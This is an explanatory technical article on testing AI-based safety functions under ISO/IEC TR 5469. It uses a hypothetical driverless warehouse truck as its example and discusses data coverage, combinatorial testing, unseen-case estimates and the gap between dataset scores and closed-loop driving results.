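# System-level testing and incident feedback for safety functions that use AI

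## Safety functions that contain a learned component

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with systems that detect a dangerous situation and respond to it. One example is a light curtain that halts a press when a hand crosses the beam. Halting the press is a safety function, which is a function that brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazard. For a long time, engineers could specify what a safety function had to do and test it against that specification. This method is not enough for some newer safety functions, which depend on a component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. Nobody can collect data on every situation in which the network will be used, so a good score on a stored set of images does not by itself show that the machine is safe. Engineers therefore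 also test the whole machine, in simulation and on hardware, and after release they use incident reports to correct both the machine and the tests.

The main general document on this approach is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It came out on 8 January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report applies to any industry, but most of the published evidence on how well the approach works comes from automated driving, so conclusions about factories and warehouses often rest on results from cars.

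### Hazards, integrity levels and operating conditions

The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which covers all kinds of electrical and electronic safety systems. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) illustrates the standard's idea of a safety function with two examples, the emergency stop, which a person triggers, typically by hitting a red button, and the protective stop, which the machine's own safeguards trigger.

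Work on a new machine starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically list what can go wrong, how badly and how often, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. They derive safety requirements from this list. IEC 61508 gives an order of preference for reducing intolerable risks. The first choice is to design the hazard out, for instance by giving trucks and pedestrians separate aisles. The second is to add guards and protective devices, which include safety functions. The last is to give users instructions.

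IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how much they must reduce risk. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* describes four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 protects against the highest risks. Each level has a band of tolerable dangerous failure rates, and each step up lowers the band by a factor of ten. Machine builders also use a parallel scale from ISO 13849, with performance levels a to e.

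A failure rate suits a relay that wears out better than it suits what engineers call a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause in the design and disappears only when the design is changed. Software bugs are the usual example, and the field's attention moved towards them as software took over safety functions. The errors of a trained network don't fit neatly into either category. The network will usually repeat a mistake if it is given the same image again, as faulty software would, but the number of possible images is so large that engineers typically describe its performance with statistics.

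All of this holds only within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as places, speeds, weather and lighting. A truck designed for dry indoor floors may be safe there but dangerous on a wet loading ramp. Under TR 5469, the domain for testing should parallel the domain of real operation, including how responsibilities are divided between the system and its users.

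### How a detector learns, and what "validation" means

A person detector is usually a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples. Developers collect many images, and human annotators draw a box around every person in them. The model starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers, called parameters, and uses them to predict where the boxes should be. A formula called the loss function measures how far these predictions are from the annotators' boxes. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

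The choice of training images, together with the loss function, takes the place of a written specification of what a person looks like. TR 5469 identifies several problems with this. An inspector cannot trace a particular behaviour back to a particular requirement, because there are no individual requirements. Wrong labels teach the network wrong answers. The parts of the network's behaviour are also not independent. If developers add images of people in dark clothing to deal with one risk, the new images can also change how the network handles a risk they had already dealt with. In conventional safety software, engineers try to keep such measures separate so that they can check each one alone.

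Developers hold back some of the images from training. They use one portion, the validation set, to check whether the model is still improving and decide when to stop training. They use a separate portion, the test set, to calculate the final score. "Validation" in this sense is a step in the training process. In safety engineering, the word has a much broader meaning. It means showing with evidence that the finished system meets the safety requirements for its intended use, while "verification" means checking the output of each development phase against the requirements for that phase. A detector can therefore pass validation in the machine-learning sense before anyone has mounted a camera on a truck. From here on, both words have their safety-engineering meaning, except in "validation set".

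### A hypothetical warehouse truck

The example here is a hypothetical driverless truck that moves pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. All figures about it are hypothetical too. Its operational design domain is a lit indoor hall with a dry concrete floor, at speeds up to 2 metres per second. The hazard is that the truck hits somebody. The safety function is a protective stop, which a camera-based person detector triggers when a person is in the truck's path.

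Real driverless trucks mostly do this without AI. Robotics and Automation News' *Sick launches AGV forklift safety solution* (2018) describes a typical conventional product, with two laser scanners that watch protective fields in front of and behind a forklift, an encoder that measures its speed, and a certificate for safety integrity level 2. The manufacturer wanted to solve a problem with other driverless forklifts, whose lowered forks entered the protective field and forced the truck to stop. Such a scanner detects that something is there but cannot identify it. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, and they consider AI-based perception a promising solution. Their institute, Fraunhofer IKS, is developing *PROTECT*, a prototype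 camera-based person detector for production sites. The example is therefore plausible, although the truck is invented.

Between a person stepping into the aisle and the truck standing still there are six links, and each can fail in its own way:

1. The camera turns light from the aisle into an image. Dirt on the lens or glare from an open dock door can ruin the image, and a stack of boxes can block the view of a person altogether.
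2. Software resizes the image and passes it to the network. Frames can arrive late or freeze, so that the network processes a picture of an aisle that was empty a second ago.
3. The person detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. It may miss somebody who is kneeling, or put a box around a jacket on a hook.
4. Ordinary code discards boxes with low scores, estimates the distance to each remaining person and decides whether to stop. With too high a threshold it throws away correct detections. With a bad distance estimate it treats a person in the truck's path as safely out of reach.
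5. A safety controller sends the stop command to the drive and the brakes. A crashed process or a loose connector can delay the command or lose it.
6. The brakes bring the truck to a standstill. Worn pads, a heavy load or a film of oil on the floor make that take longer.

Only the person detector learned its behaviour from data. The other five links are conventionally engineered, and a failure in any of them can still cause a collision even when the detector correctly detects a person.

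Egawa and Mariani give the IEC 61508 terms for the stages of such a mishap. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, such as the loose connector. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, such as a distance of five metres for a person who is three metres away. A failure is the loss of the required function, as when the truck does not stop. An error does not always lead to a failure. If the detector misses a person in one frame and finds them in the next, the truck still brakes, but a fraction of a second later.

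How much that fraction matters depends on the rest of the chain. A truck at speed v that takes a time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. Say the truck travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre before the brakes bite and 1 metre while they work, 2 metres in all. Now let the detector find the person half a second late, and the total is 3 metres. Let the detector work perfectly but halve the deceleration, because of oil on the floor, and the total is again 3 metres. With both troubles at once it is 4. If the person was 3.5 metres away when they came into view, the truck copes with a slow detector or a slippery floor, and hits them when it has both. A test of the detector on stored images contains no floor, so it cannot turn up this combination.

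After an accident, it may be hard to tell which part of a safety function failed. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a commentary on European Union law, imagines a forklift with a human driver and AI-supported emergency braking that fails to stop for a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. In this scenario, no record exists that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The commentary mainly criticizes the EU's decision in May 2026 to take machinery out of the direct scope of its AI Act, but the missing record is an engineering problem under any law.

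Driverless trucks have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing and certification company, explains that the truck's protective measures depend especially on the braking and personnel detection systems, and that the standard assigns a required performance level to each safety function. A revision, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), is in draft. A performance level specifies how dependable person detection must be but not how to demonstrate this for a neural network, and Fraunhofer IKS still finds no explicit methods for machine learning in the available standards.

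### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 is an attempt to fill that gap, or at least to describe it. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence wrote it in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. In November 2022 Egawa and Mariani expected it to appear the following summer, but it took about half a year longer. Its guidance is not binding. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, who designed a system along its lines in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), describe it as an initial guide that offers recommendations but leaves gaps.

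Clause 9 of the report deals with verification and validation, and four parts of it matter most here. Clause 9.3.5 covers system-level testing, which means testing the complete system and judging it by what the machine does. The report calls this "a complement to verification and validation at the detailed level", so the truck's makers would still have to test the detector on its own, against the report's criteria for test data. Clause 9.3.6 states that nobody can prepare correct answers for every possible outcome within a development project, and suggests ways round this, such as generating test data in a simulator. Clause 9.4 covers both virtual and physical testing and includes advice on checking the simulator itself. Clause 9.5, on monitoring and incident feedback, is very short. It recommends using reported incidents to keep enlarging the set of test scenarios, but gives no procedure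 for turning an incident into a test.

How much of this applies to a given product depends on its technology class and its usage level. Existing safety standards suffice for class I. For class II they are partly sufficient, and additional methods can fill the gaps. For class III the drafters knew of no adequate methods. The usage level describes the AI's role. At level A1 the AI can make decisions within a safety-related system, and at A2 it works inside such a system without making decisions, for instance as a diagnostic aid. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. AI at level C is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and AI at level D cannot affect it. The truck's detector belongs at A1, where the scheme permits learning only during development. The testing advice assumes that the detector also falls in class II. Flehmig and colleagues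 chose level D for their own system, which forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads while a ship takes on fuel. A conventional shutdown system closes the valves regardless of the forecast.

A successor that sets requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project in May 2024. Part 1 contains the requirements, and engineers are to use it alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 collects examples of application. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft, a stage at which the text can change substantially.

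IEC 61508 is also being revised. Voting on the third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027. The new text clarifies where AI falls within the standard's scope but mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends that standard and the automotive functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI, and adapts the framework of TR 5469 to cars.

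### The loop from hazard analysis to new tests

For the warehouse truck, the engineers would start with a hazard analysis that lists the situations in which the truck could hit somebody. They would turn these into tests, first of the detector on stored images, then of the complete truck in simulation and on a real floor. If the results were good enough, the manufacturer would release the truck for use within its operational design domain and collect data from every truck in service. Suppose a worker then kneels to pick up a dropped label, and a truck stops about ten centimetres away. The warehouse reports the near miss. The engineers find that their hazard analysis covered people standing and walking but not kneeling, so they add kneeling people to the analysis and the test scenarios. They retrain the detector, or lower the speed limit between the racks until they have. They then run the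 new tests and repeat all the old ones, since retraining may have broken something that used to work. The changed truck goes back into service only after these tests.

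## What limited data coverage means

Data coverage is the extent to which the training and test data include the situations that matter for safety within the operational design domain. The near miss with the kneeling worker came from a gap in coverage, because nobody had collected images of people kneeling. But "not enough data" can refer to several problems, and collecting more images solves only some of them.

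### Four shortfalls, and how they differ from drift

Even if the truck's makers have 100,000 labelled images from warehouses, they may have too few examples of some situation. For example, if the test set contains only 12 images of kneeling people, a detector that misses one kneeling person in five would still find all 12 about 7% of the time. More images of the same kind solve this problem.

The examples may also be in the wrong proportions. If nearly everyone in the images stands upright in a yellow vest, training mostly rewards the network for finding such people. The introduction to TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, warns that reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rarer but equally real ones. The right proportions depend on the purpose. To estimate how many people the detector will miss in a normal week, the makers need a test set that matches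 a normal week, but they need far more kneeling people than that to find out whether it can detect them at all.

Training data can lack a whole kind of situation, such as people kneeling. A detector trained only on standing people will probably still find some kneeling ones, so TR 5469 slightly overstates the problem when it says, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." But if the test set has no kneeling people either, the makers can't know how many the detector will find. A million more images from the same cameras in the main aisles might still contain none.

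Labels can also be wrong or missing even when the images are fine. If an annotator overlooks a person half hidden behind a pallet and draws no box, training on that image teaches the network to treat such people as background. In testing, the same error means that a correct detection counts as a false alarm and a dangerous miss counts as a correct answer. Engineers call these reference labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a technical specification, adds a note to its definition that the labels need not match the real world.

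All four shortfalls can exist on the day the truck enters service, whereas drift is a change over time. If the warehouse issues grey uniforms in March, the images from February become less representative. The kneeling gap is not drift, because workers had been kneeling in the aisles all along. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) make the same distinction in *Blind-Spot Mass*, noting that a system can have thin coverage of many rare situations even when its operation matches its training data, in which case a test for changes would correctly find none.

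A good overall score can hide thin coverage. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in thinly covered ones

where B is the share of operation that falls in thinly covered situations. If B is 2%, and the detector finds 99.5% of people in well-covered situations and 60% in the others, it finds 98.7% overall. That figure gives no hint that it misses two people in five in the thinly covered situations.

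### The four criteria for test data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 sets four criteria for test data and ties all of them to the hazard analysis.

Criterion (a) is that every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has corresponding data. The truck's makers would list the attributes that identify each scenario, such as "posture: kneeling; place: aisle", and search the dataset for matching images. A scenario with no matching images is easy to notice, but the check covers only scenarios that the hazard analysis includes. Before the near miss, the truck could have passed criterion (a), because kneeling people were absent from the analysis as well as from the images.

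Criterion (b) is whether the data cover all reasonable variations of each risky situation. For example, a kneeling person may be facing away from the truck, behind a pallet, in dark clothing or under failed lamps. The makers would check how these and other attributes are distributed across all the images of kneeling people. If all those images come from a single hall with a yellow floor, a good score may only show that the detector finds people who kneel on yellow floors. The remedies in the clause include collecting more data, generating some in simulation and removing real images to restore the balance.

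Under criterion (c), the test data should be large and diverse enough to cover every possible state of the trained system. Nobody can achieve this for a network that takes in whole images. The practical advice is to base the amount of test data on how far the safety function has to reduce the risk, how much data the training needed, and how complex the operational domain is. The truck therefore needs more test images of people stepping out from between racks, where the stop is the only protection, than of people behind a fence.

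Criterion (d) is that results stay stable under small variations that a human would consider irrelevant. If the makers brighten an image slightly or shift it by a few pixels, the box should stay around the kneeling worker. Metamorphic testing can check this without new labels because it tests a relation between two outputs. Stable results can still be wrong, however, since a detector might miss the worker in every version of the image. TR 5469 also recommends keeping test data independent of training data, with separate teams handling each if necessary, so that the makers notice when the network has merely memorized its examples.

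### How many combinations there are

Criterion (b) quickly becomes hard to meet. An encounter might be described by ten attributes: the person's posture, clothing, load, distance, direction of movement and degree of concealment, plus the lighting, the background, the state of the lens and the truck's speed. If each attribute has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Staging and photographing one combination per minute, day and night, would take about two years and yield a single image of each.

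Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values. The ten attributes form 45 pairs of attributes with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 in total. Each staged scene contains 45 of these, so a small number of well-chosen scenes can cover them all. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 tests as the minimum for seven attributes with four values, so ten attributes need at least 21. A known design covers fifteen such attributes in 26 tests, so ten need at most 26. Covering every pair therefore takes between 21 and 26 scenes, compared with about a million for every combination.

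This shortcut rests on empirical evidence. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes studies in which one or two factors caused most software failures and nearly all failures involved at most six. In one web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, roughly 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% came from an interaction between values.

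Covering every pair of values still leaves out most combinations of three. The ten attributes have 7,680 such combinations, and 26 scenes can contain at most 3,120 of them. The scenes will more likely than not miss a fault that appears only when somebody kneels, wears dark clothing and is under a failed lamp. NIST advises covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance. For the truck, that requires at least 256 scenes for combinations of four and 4,096 for combinations of six, and more in practice.

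It is also doubtful that a pattern from conventional software holds for neural networks. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a simulated scene in which a detector found both a car and a pedestrian. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were both changed from blue to white, the detector missed the car. When a different type of vehicle in the same white replaced the car, it found the vehicle but missed the pedestrian. Whether it found the pedestrian therefore depended on which vehicle was nearby. The paper gives this as a reason to test combinations of factors, but notes that a fault may need more factors than the tests combine.

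The same idea can measure an existing dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid value combinations that appear in the data. A second measure compares two datasets. If the trucks' logs contain 600 pairs of values and 30 of those are absent from the training images, the difference is 30/600, or 5%, and the next round of data collection can target those 30 pairs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a variant that uses expert knowledge to shorten the list of combinations when it becomes unmanageable. All these measures count a pair as covered after one image, and all depend on the list of attributes, so a dataset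 can reach 100% coverage with no images of kneeling people if nobody listed posture.

### The Good–Turing estimate of what is still unseen

Statistics offers a rough way to size up the situations that nobody listed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls, from which somebody draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After n draws, what is the chance that the next ball has a new colour? The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

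f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of colours that have come up exactly once.

Suppose the trucks have logged 10,000 encounters with people, and the engineers have sorted them into kinds, 50 of which appear exactly once. Then about 50/10,000, or 0.5%, of future encounters will be of a kind not yet seen. This is because exactly 50 of the logged encounters have no match in kind among the other 9,999, and the next encounter is about as likely to have no match in the log. With 400 encounters a day, the trucks would at first meet a new kind about twice a day. Most of these encounters will probably be harmless, and the detector may handle them well.

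The estimate assumes that past and future encounters are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Engineers can easily break the independence by accident, for example by counting images instead of encounters. A camera that films one kneeling worker for ten seconds at 20 frames per second produces 200 images. If each image is counted, a kind of encounter that occurred once has a count of 200, so it is not included in f₁ and the estimate is too low.

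Drift violates the other half of the assumption. If the log dates from spring and the warehouse starts a dimly lit night shift in autumn, the 0.5% describes only the earlier conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for a difference between test and operation, but only when the developers know how much more or less likely each input is in the test than in operation. Makers can correct for deliberately filming three times as many kneeling people, but not for a change they haven't noticed.

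Engineers can also go wrong if they check the estimate every week and stop testing once it looks low enough. Every check is another chance of a misleadingly low value, so an error bound meant for one planned check no longer holds. Li and colleagues derive a bound that stays valid however often developers check. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, counting new kinds of failure instead of new kinds of situation. On average it took 3,045 sessions to establish, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A protective stop would need a bound far below 10%. Li and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't account for how bad a failure is, and that no method based on sampling can bound the harm from an event too rare to turn up in the sample. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazardous situations have a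 long tail of rare types, finding enough of them before release may be unaffordable.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a "kind". Pal and colleagues analysed 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors on two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The thinly covered share grew each time, although the data stayed the same. Their main result is that about 95% of operation falls in states with fewer than five examples, both in another set of sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions. The agreement between these two datasets is weak evidence of a general law, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the states. They also calculated the 95% figure from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, rather than from the Good–Turing formula. The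 truck's makers should therefore derive the kinds from the hazard analysis before anyone looks at the counts. Otherwise they could lower the estimate by merging kinds.

### Coverage of driving-scenario databases

Most work on applying coverage measures to safety testing concerns driving. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in, from drone recordings of German motorways. They attached 18 tags for details such as vehicle type and position, and checked whether every pairing of tag and category occurred often enough. When they required ten scenarios per pairing, coverage was 100%. The rarest pairing had 12 scenarios, so requiring more than 12 would lower the score.

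De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list, and adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. That category is sensible, but a useless one such as "driving on a motorway" would also raise it to 100%. They therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which depends on whether the data or the scenarios are missing relevant details, and leave measuring completeness to future work.

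Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, come closer to measuring coverage. They treat collecting scenarios like collecting football stickers, where the last few missing ones take the longest to find. A neural network sorted motorway scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then added one hypothetical category, chose how rare it would be, and simulated how many scenarios they would need to collect to have a 95% probability of seeing every category.

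| Categories | Imaginary category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues' dataset had about 14,000 scenarios, enough only for the top left cell. In the right-hand column, the number of categories hardly matters, because nearly all the scenarios are collected while waiting for the imaginary category to appear. In the left-hand column, finer sorting creates even rarer real categories, which raises the number of scenarios needed roughly ninefold. The counts don't apply directly to real roads, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common.

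### Why ordinary software testing does not close the gap

Conventional programs also have more possible inputs than anyone can test, but testers can design tests from both the written specification and the structure of the code, and the two usually correspond. For example, if the specification requires a stop below three metres, the code contains a comparison with three metres. A tester tries 2.9 and 3.1 metres, and a code-coverage tool confirms that both branches ran.

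Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 explains why most learned components lack this correspondence. The detector has no written requirement or line of code specifically for kneeling people. Its program is typically a long series of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every image, so one photograph of an empty aisle can produce nearly complete code coverage. The detector's behaviour depends on its learned parameters. Although the calculation is deterministic, engineers cannot predict the output for a new image by reading the calculation.

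Data added for one hazard can disturb the response to another, so earlier results for every hazard may no longer hold after retraining. Even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The clause also lists drift, which can invalidate a thorough analysis after release.

### Remedies for small datasets

When real images are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. A simulator can place a kneeling worker in a thousand lighting conditions, and the labels are exact because the program records where it drew the person. This helps with rare or dangerous situations that developers have anticipated, but not with postures that nobody programmed. It also fails when rendered people differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output, such as how a reflective vest glares.

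Augmentation is a cheaper method in which the makers flip, crop or darken existing images. It suits criterion (d) well, but ten thousand altered copies of images of 12 kneeling workers still show the same 12 workers, so they add little evidence about anyone else. Careless alterations can also introduce wrong labels, for example when a crop removes the person but keeps the bounding box.

A third option is back-to-back testing, in which the makers run independently built versions of the detector on the same images and compare the outputs. Where the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong, so people need to examine only those images. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that the versions share. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses are kneeling people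 whom neither can find, both miss the same person about once in 200. TR 5469 warns that versions trained on the same source of data will likely fail to address criteria (a) and (b). A different network design is therefore not enough, and the second version needs to be trained on different images, preferably from other warehouses.

For systems whose correct outputs are hard to define, TR 5469 also suggests a redesign in which the safety function no longer depends on the AI, which moves the AI to usage level C. On the truck, a laser scanner would trigger the protective stop for any obstacle, and the camera would only slow the truck earlier when it recognized a person. A gap in the images would then matter much less, but the truck would again stop for every stray box, the kind of restriction that made camera-based detection attractive.

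## Why component scores do not settle system safety

Suppose the truck's makers let the camera control the protective stop, and the detector finds people in 95% of the test images that contain one. That figure comes from a component-level test, which evaluates the AI component alone, usually by scoring its outputs on a stored dataset. A system-level test would check whether the complete truck stopped before reaching the worker, regardless of the detector's outputs. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of self-driving software, compares the component-level test to a unit test in ordinary software, which checks one piece of a program on its own.

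Scoring stored images is also an open-loop test, because the detector's output for one image has no effect on the next image. In a closed loop, the system's actions change what it senses next. For example, when the truck brakes, its nose dips, the camera tilts towards the floor and the next image shows less of the aisle. System-level tests usually run in a closed loop, but they can also be open-loop. If engineers put the truck on a stand, play a recorded video to its camera and watch whether the brakes engage, they are testing the complete system in an open loop, because braking does not change the video.

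### Two detectors with the same score

If the camera takes 20 frames per second, ten frames cover half a second, in which the truck travels 1 metre at full speed. If a detector misses 5% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses ten particular frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. With 400 encounters a day and one such stretch of ten frames in each, it would miss all ten about once in 70 million years.

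Another detector might find everyone except crouching workers, who appear in 5% of the frames. It would also score 95%. But when a worker crouches in the aisle, it would miss them in all ten frames and in every frame after that until the truck hits the worker. If all encounters last equally long, the detector would miss the worker throughout about 20 encounters every day.

Real detectors fall between these two. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a worker in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

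The makers could tell the two detectors apart without testing them on a truck, either by scoring video sequences and counting the longest run of misses for each person, or by reporting results for crouching people separately. The example is therefore a stronger argument against using a single average than against component-level tests in general. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, similarly warns that metrics reduce information and can obscure safety issues.

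However, no score on stored images accounts for the truck. In the earlier example of a worker who comes into view 3.5 metres ahead, the detector has 15 frames to spare on a dry floor but only 5 on an oily one.

### Steering networks tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues ran two experiments on how far offline and online testing agree. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used two neural networks that steer a car, and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) added a third. Each network takes in camera images of the road and outputs a steering angle. All three came from a 2016 competition and are now mainly of historical interest.

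The researchers generated road scenarios in a commercial simulator and tested each network on every scenario in two ways. In the dataset test, the network received images from a correct drive along the road, and its score was its average error against the correct steering angles. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car itself, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

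The researchers needed comparable pass marks for the two scores. They counted a departure of about one metre as a safety violation. A car travelling at 30 km/h, 2.5 degrees off course, drifts about one metre in 2.7 seconds, which they took as a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. So they set the limit for the dataset test at an average error of 2.5 degrees.

In the 2019 study, with 50 scenarios, the two tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. Every disagreement went the same way, with a pass on the dataset and a violation in closed loop. The 2021 study used 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values of 32 attributes such as weather and road type:

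| Network | Violations in closed loop | Of these, passed the dataset test | Failed the dataset test | Of these, no violation in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 1 |

The dataset test thus missed 150 of 224 violations. When it found a large average error, the car committed a violation in every case in 2019 and in 74 of 76 cases in 2021. The two exceptions were just over the limit, on roads too short for the car to drift further. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the cars committed violations in 83% of all runs.

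Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed violations to small errors that accumulate. In one run, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A car that points 1 degree off course at 30 km/h drifts about 15 centimetres per second, or 1.5 metres in ten seconds. This drift never appears in tests on stored images, because each image shows the road from the correct position regardless of the network's previous output.

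Closed-loop tests are slow. One scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes, and the project took around 350 hours of simulation for just over 700 scenarios. The researchers therefore looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, under which a dataset result would be as good as a closed-loop one. They trained a rule-finding algorithm on their results and then ran extra scenarios to check each rule. The best rule for predicting agreement held in only 71% of cases, so they concluded that dataset results could not reduce the need for closed-loop tests in practice.

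### A replication that disagreed

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that the averaging had caused much of the disagreement. If a car drives well for a minute and then badly for three seconds before leaving the road, its average error over the whole run can still be low. They retrained two of the networks for a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and for a simulated copy of it. They provoked failures by corrupting the camera images with effects such as fog or blur, then scored only the three seconds before the car left the track.

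With this scoring, the two kinds of test agreed in 94% and 100% of the simulated runs and in 83% and 86% of the physical ones. So the errors that led to a failure were usually visible in the individual predictions. But choosing which three seconds to score required knowing when the car had driven off the track. The result is therefore much less useful for predicting a failure from a dataset than for explaining one afterward. Corrupted images may also produce larger and more sudden errors than the slow drift in the earlier study.

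Results from the physical car also weaken the claim that a large error always leads to a violation. In 9 of its 36 failure-free runs, the car stayed on the track even though the network's error was above the limit. Sometimes the network merely drove differently from the human whose steering was used as the correct answer, for instance by turning into a bend a few frames earlier.

### Current driving models

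The gap persists in newer end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six published models and one of its own on 269 turns at junctions, in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. Four of the published models have scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates short plans made from recorded frames. On NAVSIM's turns, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded under a strict rule. When the same models had to drive in the simulators, they completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient.

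Some of this gap may come from the simulators. One model completed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, which is hard to explain by driving skill alone. Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations, including flaws in the rendered images, and found that they did not account for the failures. They also measured the effect that Ul Haq's team had inferred. Inside a junction, one model's plans strayed more than half a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from positions in the recorded human drive, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven itself into. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports a similar effect for another model, which came close to collisions far more often in closed loop than the drives in its training data did.

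Dataset scores still give some information about how a system will perform, but how much depends on what they measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same models on open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks. The distance between the planned path and the human's path was a poor predictor of closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven models, where −1 would be perfect prediction. NAVSIM's score, which penalizes collisions and leaving the road, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But eight models is a small sample, and the score's collision component alone reached only 0.45. The closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving, so it measures more than safety. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that the best of five models on recorded data was not the best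 in closed loop, although the same model was worst in both.

A strong correlation between dataset rankings and driving rankings wouldn't settle whether a system is safe either. Models with better dataset scores would tend to drive better than the others, but all of them might still be too dangerous to use.

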